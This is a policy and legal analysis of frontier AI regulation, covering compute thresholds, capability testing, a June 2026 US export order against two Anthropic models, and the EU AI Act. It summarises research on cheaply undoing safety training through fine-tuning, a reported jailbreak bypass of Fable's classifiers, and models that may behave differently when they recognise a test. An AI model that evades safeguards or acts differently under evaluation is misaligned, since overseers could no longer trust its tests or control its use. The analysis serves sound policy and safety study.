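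| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10^26 operations, then tiers by revenue and spending | Developer reports intended uses | New report after a substantial modification |

An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 created a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models" but did not define the term, as Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes. It gave agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for deciding which models qualify. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* warns developers to understand whether their models could be covered, although they may not know the criteria.

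One advantage of a secret test is that developers can't aim just below its limit. Anderljung and Hazell compare precise rules to speed cameras whose locations drivers know, and Nvidia's H20, which came in 32 points under a published limit, is a good example. But a secret test also raises the same problem of fair notice as the paraphernalia and press cases. Secrecy is tolerable in a voluntary scheme but would be much harder to defend in one with penalties. Later that month, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models through an export order.

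### How well compute predicts ability

A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate as developers learn to reach the same performance with less computing power. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate had continued, a result that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order would need about 4 × 10^24 by December 2026. The estimate is uncertain, and the paper's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time implies a reduction by a factor of between 7 and 190 over the same period.

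The chip speeds and training time reported for DeepSeek's V3 model imply that training it took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the American threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 reasoning model on V3. Gupta and Reddie count R1 among the state-of-the-art models that Chinese firms have trained on export-compliant chips. A Californian company that trained the same model would not have been a frontier developer under SB 53.

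At the same time, the largest companies keep spending more on training, so a figure chosen to catch only the frontier gradually catches more models as well as missing dangerous small ones. Raising the number would help with the first error and worsen the second. (The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.)

Legislators have made these numbers slow to change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them. A federal bill from September 2025 would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The 2023 order let the Commerce Secretary update the technical conditions directly.

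Small specialised systems are a different problem because many were never near the threshold. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a data set of Chinese origin made to train a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

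This is strong evidence against using training compute to decide which AI systems are weapons. It is weaker evidence against SB 53, which concerns incidents that could kill or injure dozens of people through, for example, expert help with a pathogen. Lawmakers can reasonably regulate a targeting model under one law and a chatbot under another. The California legislature acknowledged that smaller developers' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

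A user can also use compute after training, such as by having a model try a problem many times and keeping an answer that works. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) tested a DeepSeek model on a set of real software repairs. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, while the best single-attempt result from any system at the time was 43%. The extra attempts do not count toward the training compute total that the state laws rely on.

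The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as it can with many software repairs. A computer can often check exploits too, since an exploit either breaks in or fails. The advantage is smaller for tasks such as designing a pathogen, where checking an answer takes a laboratory.

### What capability tests miss

The same experiment shows how careless testing can understate a model's capability. An official who gave the model only one attempt at each repair would have recorded less than a third of what a user could get from it with repeated attempts.

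In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas (2023) reviewed published ways of improving a finished model's capabilities, such as giving it tools or better supporting software. They estimated that most of these techniques produced the same gain as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some the same gain as increasing it more than twentyfold. Where a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

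On those figures, a fivefold gain could make a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations perform, on some tasks, like one at the legal threshold. The estimates come from separate benchmarks and the gains don't simply add up, so a regulator can't derive a general correction factor from them. They do suggest that a test should include the tools and effort a determined user would apply.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models that can recognise a test may behave differently during it. Anderljung and Hazell doubt that any assessment before release will be complete, because the uses of large models trained on raw data are hard to foresee.

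Tests can also overstate danger. Gupta and Reddie discuss the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark that tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A model might answer its questions well and still be unable to work out a viable way to make a chemical weapon. They want regulators to test whether a model can complete the dangerous task, under controlled conditions and on different hardware.

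### How cheaply people remove safeguards

Evidence about safeguards bears directly on the phrase "could be easily modified". In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used one graphics chip to modify language models. Meta had spent heavily on training the largest of these to refuse harmful requests, but after the modification it refused only about 1% of them on two standard tests.

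Keeping a model's weights closed did not always prevent users from weakening its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues undermined the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. OpenAI could at least change that service or close an account, while Meta could not recall a model once it had been downloaded.

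These models are old, but the results support disregarding safeguards, as the 2023 order does, at least for models with published weights. If users can remove a model's refusals for $200, officials who test only the version that refuses will miss what users can make it do.

It is harder to give a model knowledge it never acquired than to undo its training to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the training data. The resulting models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material, far more than earlier protections had. But they could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the request. A good reading of "easily modified" would cover a model that has the knowledge but declines to help. It would usually exempt one that lacks the knowledge, provided the tests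 included realistic attempts to add it.

### Intent, capability or use

Anderljung and Hazell's case for restricting capabilities depends on what authorities could still do later. A model that predicts toxins is a good candidate for restriction, because a chemical attack is hard to contain and a developer could block highly toxic results while letting approved researchers see them. A language model that writes fraudulent emails is a weaker candidate, because a fraudulent email can look very much like honest marketing. For such emails, they put more weight on security systems and on measures that help others trace or detect the messages.

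The burden a restriction places on legitimate users also matters, and it differs greatly between SB 53 and the MONITOR Act. A crude compute threshold does limited damage when it mainly creates paperwork for a few rich companies. If developers whose models crossed the threshold had to wait for permission to release them, the rule would do far more damage each time it covered a harmless model, and the government would need a better test of danger to justify the delay.

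Gupta and Reddie would replace compute with a definition of "AI weaponization". It covers the "intentional employment" of an AI system to cause harm or gain an asymmetric advantage in conflict, or an "objective immediate capability" to do so. It also covers materially helping someone else do these things. The court in *Lachman* required both intent and capability, but this definition requires only one. It would therefore cover a developer who declares a harmless purpose for a system with that capability, as well as a terrorist who uses a weak model.

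The definition covers a model only if its dangerous ability is immediate or could be reached through "low-resource modifications", so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets is exempt. "Low-resource" is more informative than "easily", although someone would still have to specify what level of resources counts as low.

The breadth of Gupta and Reddie's definition is a bigger difficulty. They treat a system that can generate exploits for unknown flaws as a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended, which would cover Claude Mythos Preview even when people use it to repair software. Their idea of asymmetric advantage also extends to logistics. In the invented example of 100 software tools, a rule that applied when a tool met either test caught every dangerous tool and 21 harmless ones. Meeting a definition this broad would be a better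 reason to examine a system than to ban it.

One proposal would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation run continuously updated tests, and change export thresholds when the tests showed that a dangerous task had become possible on cheaper hardware. Its proponents admit that companies could train for the tests and that firms with better access to the testing facilities would gain an advantage.

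Other critics would regulate how people use models rather than the models themselves. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or operating in a high-risk setting, and that smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wang and colleagues similarly argued for rules about use cases. The argument is persuasive for hiring, lending and medicine, where a regulator can find the company using the system and order it to stop. It is much weaker for a published model that an anonymous attacker runs at home. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a law with a 10^26 threshold, though it mostly requires companies to publish and report information.

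## The June 2026 export order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that no foreigner could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without an export licence. The department restricted the models by name and published no criteria that they had met. Anthropic had released Fable for general use, with safeguards meant to block hacking tasks, and had given Mythos only to selected organisations for defending software. The order, which lasted 18 days, made no allowance for these purposes or for the safeguards.

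### One model, two products

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer questions about hacking or biology instead. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software.

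Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

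The government already distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Officials had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

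The government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The models stayed up, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

### The three letters

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about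 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

The order was an "is informed" letter, the same tool the department used in 2025 to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The department does not consult the public on such letters or publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that officials have regularly used these letters for chip exports to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. This letter was the first to cover every foreigner in the world.

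Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. It did not change the restrictions on Fable. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that his third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos returned only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving other partners access.

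### What the Amazon report proved

Officials and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of the same report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the government's account mainly to David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a bypass enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that Amazon and five other companies had reportedly unlocked the underlying model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that officials had given it no details in their first call.

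Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described the flaws that Fable had found as few, minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June the company gave a fuller account, adding that in one case Fable had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5.

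Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its claim is specific, and Amazon and the government had the report and could check it. The comparison is good evidence that finding the reported flaws did not require an exceptional model, but weaker evidence about what a better bypass could do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind safeguards. The company also thinks someone will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

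An official could therefore reasonably have treated Amazon's finding as an early warning. But outside and internal testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested the original safeguards and an improved version and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

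None of this explains why the order covered Mythos, since the bypass concerned Fable. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported another motive, a suspicion that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this account had a single source and that Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was right, the problem was Anthropic's control over who used Mythos, which better safeguards on Fable would not have fixed.

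### Dangerous compared with what?

Hoefer distinguishes two tests for whether a model needs control. The first is whether the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, while the second is only whether it has a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first test, because restricting Fable would deny an attacker very little if Kimi K2.7 could do the same work. Kimi's existence is irrelevant under the second test.

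The June order looks like the second kind, and Hoefer gives a serious argument for it. A government can't take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may mean acting too late. The test is also easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. Its weakness is that nearly every leading model has some ability that an official could call sensitive. Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Applying a capability test to only one company's models when others have similar abilities will look like punishment, whatever the motive.

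The order also gave Fable's safeguards almost no weight. A classifier changes what customers can get from the product, unlike a "for tobacco use only" label on a bong. It is more like the switch in *Lachman* that limited the control panel to the small press. But the Indian laboratory could turn that switch back at any time, while a Fable user had to find a way past safeguards on computers that Anthropic controlled and monitored. Anthropic could then fix the weakness for every user at once. A hosted model should be judged by what a determined user could get from it before the developer noticed, which is more than the advertised product offers and less than the model can do without safeguards.

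Safeguards ultimately affected the government's decision. It lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The security specialist Katie Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, as Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported.

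### Was anything exported?

The Commerce Department can require an export licence only for an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. If an accountant in Toronto types a question to Fable and reads the reply, the model stays on a server in the United States. It is legally unclear whether Anthropic has sent anything to Canada that the department may control.

The letter cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That regulation is an end-use control, yet the letter applied it to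 the accountant in Toronto as well as to a Russian officer. Officials may have thought they could not tell dangerous users from harmless ones, which was why they restricted powerful chips for every buyer in China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

Neither authority establishes what the export was. The easiest candidate is the model's weights, since a foreign power that had them could run the model on its own computers. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law, even though the government had rescinded the rule that would have listed them. But Anthropic does not send the weights to its customers, so a control on weights would not cover the accountant.

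The order could reach Anthropic's foreign employees through the deemed-export rule. That rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a German engineer in San Francisco opens a file of model weights, Anthropic has arguably exported them to Germany. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on such access could have excluded some of the people needed to repair Fable.

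A second possibility is that the model's answers are the export. Export law defines technology partly by what the information is needed for, so it can cover an AI model's answer as well as an engineer's drawing. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions about weapons. Every model produced information that probably counted as controlled military data in at least one category, although nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. The article argues that the developer is the exporter in such cases and may be liable even if a user tricked the model.

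This theory would justify restricting an answer that helps someone build a listed weapon, but not restricting the accountant's spreadsheet formula. The letter named the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or which controlled items those answers would help someone make.

The government wanted to stop access to the running model, which the rules fit worst. BIS had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A 2016 rule added that "theoretical or potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing statute did not go that far. Even the BIS rule on rented chips works by restricting deliveries to the data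 centre.

Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy a model's abilities by distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes recover something like the source code this way, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the possibility of extracting a secret has not been enough to trigger the rule.

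Lawyers disagreed about how much this mattered. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". Under the existing rules, Phillips-Robins has the better argument about ordinary users, and Loveless about employees who handle the weights. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

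### A standard, a comparison and a way out

Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what technical evaluations supported the order and whether officials had judged other models by the same standard. It also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, how long a decision would take and who would make it. An exporter of radiators can find answers to most such questions in the published regulations, but Anthropic had only instructions for applying for a licence, with no published test to meet.

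Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of this in July. He told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. He also said that "is informed" letters did not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through, according to S&P Global (2026). This may be procedurally correct, but it means the department cut off a whole product with less scrutiny than it would use to approve one sale.

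The partner exemption of 26 June freed some users from the order. It was an end-use control in reverse, because it started from a ban on all foreigners and then exempted the organisations that officials trusted. Lutnick wrote that he had evaluated "diversion risks" and found the safeguards appropriate, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. This was a sensible way to get Mythos back to companies that run critical infrastructure. But his letter, which he reserved the right to change "at any time", listed names rather than conditions, so a hospital left off the list could not look up how to join.

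Anthropic offered more lasting commitments when the order ended. It would give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common standard for the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would consider four things:

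- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

The first item supplies the comparison with rival models that the order lacked. Amazon's finding would score very low on it if Anthropic's facts are right and high if Sacks's account is right, so the scale would at least show both sides which fact to check. The published outline doesn't set a score at which a government should step in. Because the outline comes from companies that the result would affect, officials have a reason to set that score themselves.

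### The case for acting fast

Defenders of the letter can point out that the alternative was slow, since the United States took almost eight years to turn the 2013 agreement on intrusion software into a working rule. A dangerous model could cause harm in an afternoon, and Hoefer accepts that governments often begin with one-off actions because events move faster than rulemaking. The letter also worked, because Anthropic controlled the servers and cut off all users of both models in under five hours. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has none. That is a good objection to sorting users by nationality, but the servers were a chokepoint for shutting off access entirely.

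The need for speed explains why officials skipped a public consultation, but not why they gave Anthropic no reasons or why the order had no end date. A letter that lapsed after two weeks unless the department produced evidence would have stopped Fable just as quickly. The government also had some time to prepare, since it had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

The benefit of a fast shutdown also depends on whether attackers can use other models instead. An essay in Lawfare accepts that controls on a model like Mythos could be justified if its safeguards failed, but warns that Chinese models have nearly caught up despite years of chip controls. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models, Chinese models with published weights rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of use among the top models in 2026. These figures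 show that many users already have alternatives that a US export order can't shut off, although OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users and the figures don't show that export controls caused the shift.

### A voluntary framework with an export power behind it

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed the executive order on "covered frontier models". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaimed any power to create a licensing requirement. It asked developers to let the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before release and to help choose trusted partners for early access. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the classified threshold for coverage was to depend on hacking ability. Coverage would therefore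 depend on a model's capability, regardless of the developer's purpose.

After the June order, companies had a strong reason to volunteer. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward, he replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In a post quoted by the Miami Herald, Lutnick announced Fable's return and said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it.

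The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". That seems right for any company that expects an export letter if it refuses, although the June letter is legally weak, so a determined company has some room to resist.

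Much of the argument is now about who should license models and how, since Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to create a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, and Rozenshtein also calls for a statute with meaningful standards. The bills before Congress would provide such a statute. Critics such as Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, doubt that licensing would help at all, because criminals ignore export rules and people would eventually find the same flaws without AI. Jenkins would focus instead on making computer systems harder to break into. Governments need to do that anyway, but repairs take time, and delaying a model's release can give defenders a head start if they get early access.

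## Intended purpose and general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The American order against Fable and Mythos came without published criteria. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains two sets of criteria. It classifies AI systems, the finished products people use, mainly by their intended purpose, and the general-purpose models inside them by what the models can do. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model is subject to both sets.

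The second test was a late addition. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues recount that the European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk according to their intended purpose. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no particular purpose, and legislators argued until the last minute about how to cover products like it. The European Parliament wanted public disclosures about every foundation model, while the Council, which represents national governments, preferred a voluntary code because it feared that regulation would hold back young European firms. The Commission proposed heavier duties for the most capable models, and the final law has tiers of this kind.

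Legislators changed the Act again before its strictest rules short of a ban, those for "high-risk" systems, had taken effect. Technical standards were late, and the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. More than 110 European businesses joined a campaign for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the rules once standards and guidance were available, but the European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation also banned certain tools for making sexual images from 2 December 2026.

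| Rules for | Start date |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems in products with their own EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The date for older models comes from an official set of answers by the European Commission (2025).

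### What the provider intends

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The evidence of purpose is what the provider says in instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Unlike American paraphernalia law, the European definition doesn't mention how people in the community use a product, so the provider controls nearly all the evidence.

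The Act uses a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a border officer might use a translation program to guess whether an asylum seeker is lying. Even if the program's maker could foresee this use, the program's intended purpose would still be translation.

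The distinction matters because the high-risk class depends largely on purpose. A system can enter the class in two ways. It can have one of the particular uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. It can also be a product that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. This second route depends only partly on purpose, because a component counts as a safety component if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever the maker intended.

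Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. They must also show in a "conformity assessment" that the system meets the requirements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems. Providers therefore have good reason to describe their products as something other than high-risk systems.

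In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) addressed two easy ways for providers to try to avoid high-risk classification. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended, particularly if the system's capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is also insufficient if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it. Under the draft, any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

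This approach again judges intent objectively, and it addresses the AI equivalent of a "for tobacco use only" label. It also makes capability part of a test of purpose. On this reading, a capable chatbot is high-risk unless its maker rules out the listed uses, so most makers will presumably rule them out. The Act places foreseeable misuse outside a system's purpose, while the draft counts some foreseeable uses as part of it. The two are compatible if a provider accepts use in hiring by saying nothing about it and rejects that use by forbidding it everywhere. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to the software company Secure Privacy.

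### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot built on its own model. Its terms forbid using the chatbot for hiring decisions, and its advertisements and manuals are consistent with the ban. A retailer buys the chatbot for its office staff. Its human resources department then uses the chatbot to read 300 job applications and rank the applicants, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

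At first the chatbot company is the provider, and the retailer is a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The chatbot is not high-risk, because its provider has consistently excluded the listed uses. But under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who modifies a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The retailer therefore becomes the provider when it gives the chatbot such a purpose, even if it doesn't alter any code. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a tool for ranking applicants on top of a general chatbot.

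The chatbot company's ban helped keep the chatbot out of the high-risk class and freed the company from helping the retailer comply. Normally the first provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system" but must cooperate with the new provider. It has to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The 2026 amendments spelled out these duties and added fines for neglecting them. None of these duties applies to a provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

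The retailer must therefore assess a system without any right under this rule to see how it was made. Its only realistic options may be to stop or to buy a product designed for hiring. That is fair to a business that ignored the terms, but it protects applicants only if someone notices the misuse. CERRE finds no direct duty on the retailer to tell the chatbot company how it has used the system, and a company with many customers may be unable to monitor them all.

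The ban doesn't affect the company's duties for the underlying model. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires anyone who supplies a system or model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and help it will give. That paragraph makes no exception for suppliers that prohibited the use, and CERRE considers it unclear whether a ban protects them. If the company's sales staff had shown the retailer how to sort CVs, the chatbot would probably have been high-risk from the beginning despite the ban. The company would then have been its provider, with the retailer as a deployer.

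An honest disclaimer thus moves the duties to the customer. Some customers may not realise this. CEE Legal Matters describes a similar case involving Microsoft's Copilot and quotes Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, who calls these provisions a potential "massive time bomb".

CERRE finds the law unclear when recruiters rank candidates themselves and use a chatbot only to summarise CVs or compare qualifications, and when university teachers use one to draft exam questions. It warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. CERRE published this analysis in a series that received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and such companies would benefit from a high threshold. But Lenhart and colleagues raise a similar concern about a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students, since the school might then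 have to meet risk management and documentation requirements that it can't easily fulfil.

One alternative is to place more of the burden on model developers, who know most about how their models work. Lenhart and colleagues reply that a developer can't predict every high-risk use. The developer would probably also have to tune a separate model for each use it did predict, and those models would no longer be general-purpose.

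AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, add another difficulty. A manager might tell an agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent might rank the applicants as one step without being told to. Article 25 applies when someone changes a system's purpose, and it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

### How a listed system gets out

The Act's list of sensitive uses is broad, so the Act includes an exception. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can rely on this exception if the system meets any one of four conditions.

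| The provider intends the system to | Example from hiring |
| --- | --- |
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Converting every CV to the same file format |
| Improve the result of a human activity that is already complete | Correcting the grammar in a recruiter's interview notes |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Pointing out that a manager graded applicants more harshly in March |
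| Prepare for an assessment | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

All four conditions depend on intent, but the exception to them depends on what the system does. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Ranking applicants almost certainly qualifies, so the retailer couldn't avoid high-risk status by claiming that its chatbot only "prepared" a shortlist for a human to approve.

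A provider that relies on the release must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service. It must also register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities on request. As with the American export releases, the provider must create its evidence before any inquiry. The 2026 amendments kept the registration requirement but shortened the form, removing, among other things, the summary of why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk. The database will still show which condition the provider relies on.

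No official has to approve the assessment first. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, can later reject it and require corrections. Yew and colleagues call this a "self-grading loophole" and suggest the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments. Independent review would catch more false claims, but it would also require makers of CV translators to pay for an outside assessment of a harmless product. The Commission can add, change or remove conditions, as long as it doesn't lower the overall level of protection.

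### The test for models

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its abilities. The model must be one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its developer puts it on the market. As a rough guide, under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech or generates music is excluded even if its training exceeded that figure. An unusually versatile model qualifies even if it was trained with fewer operations. Lenhart and colleagues note that the guidelines don't specify how well a model must perform a task to do it "competently".

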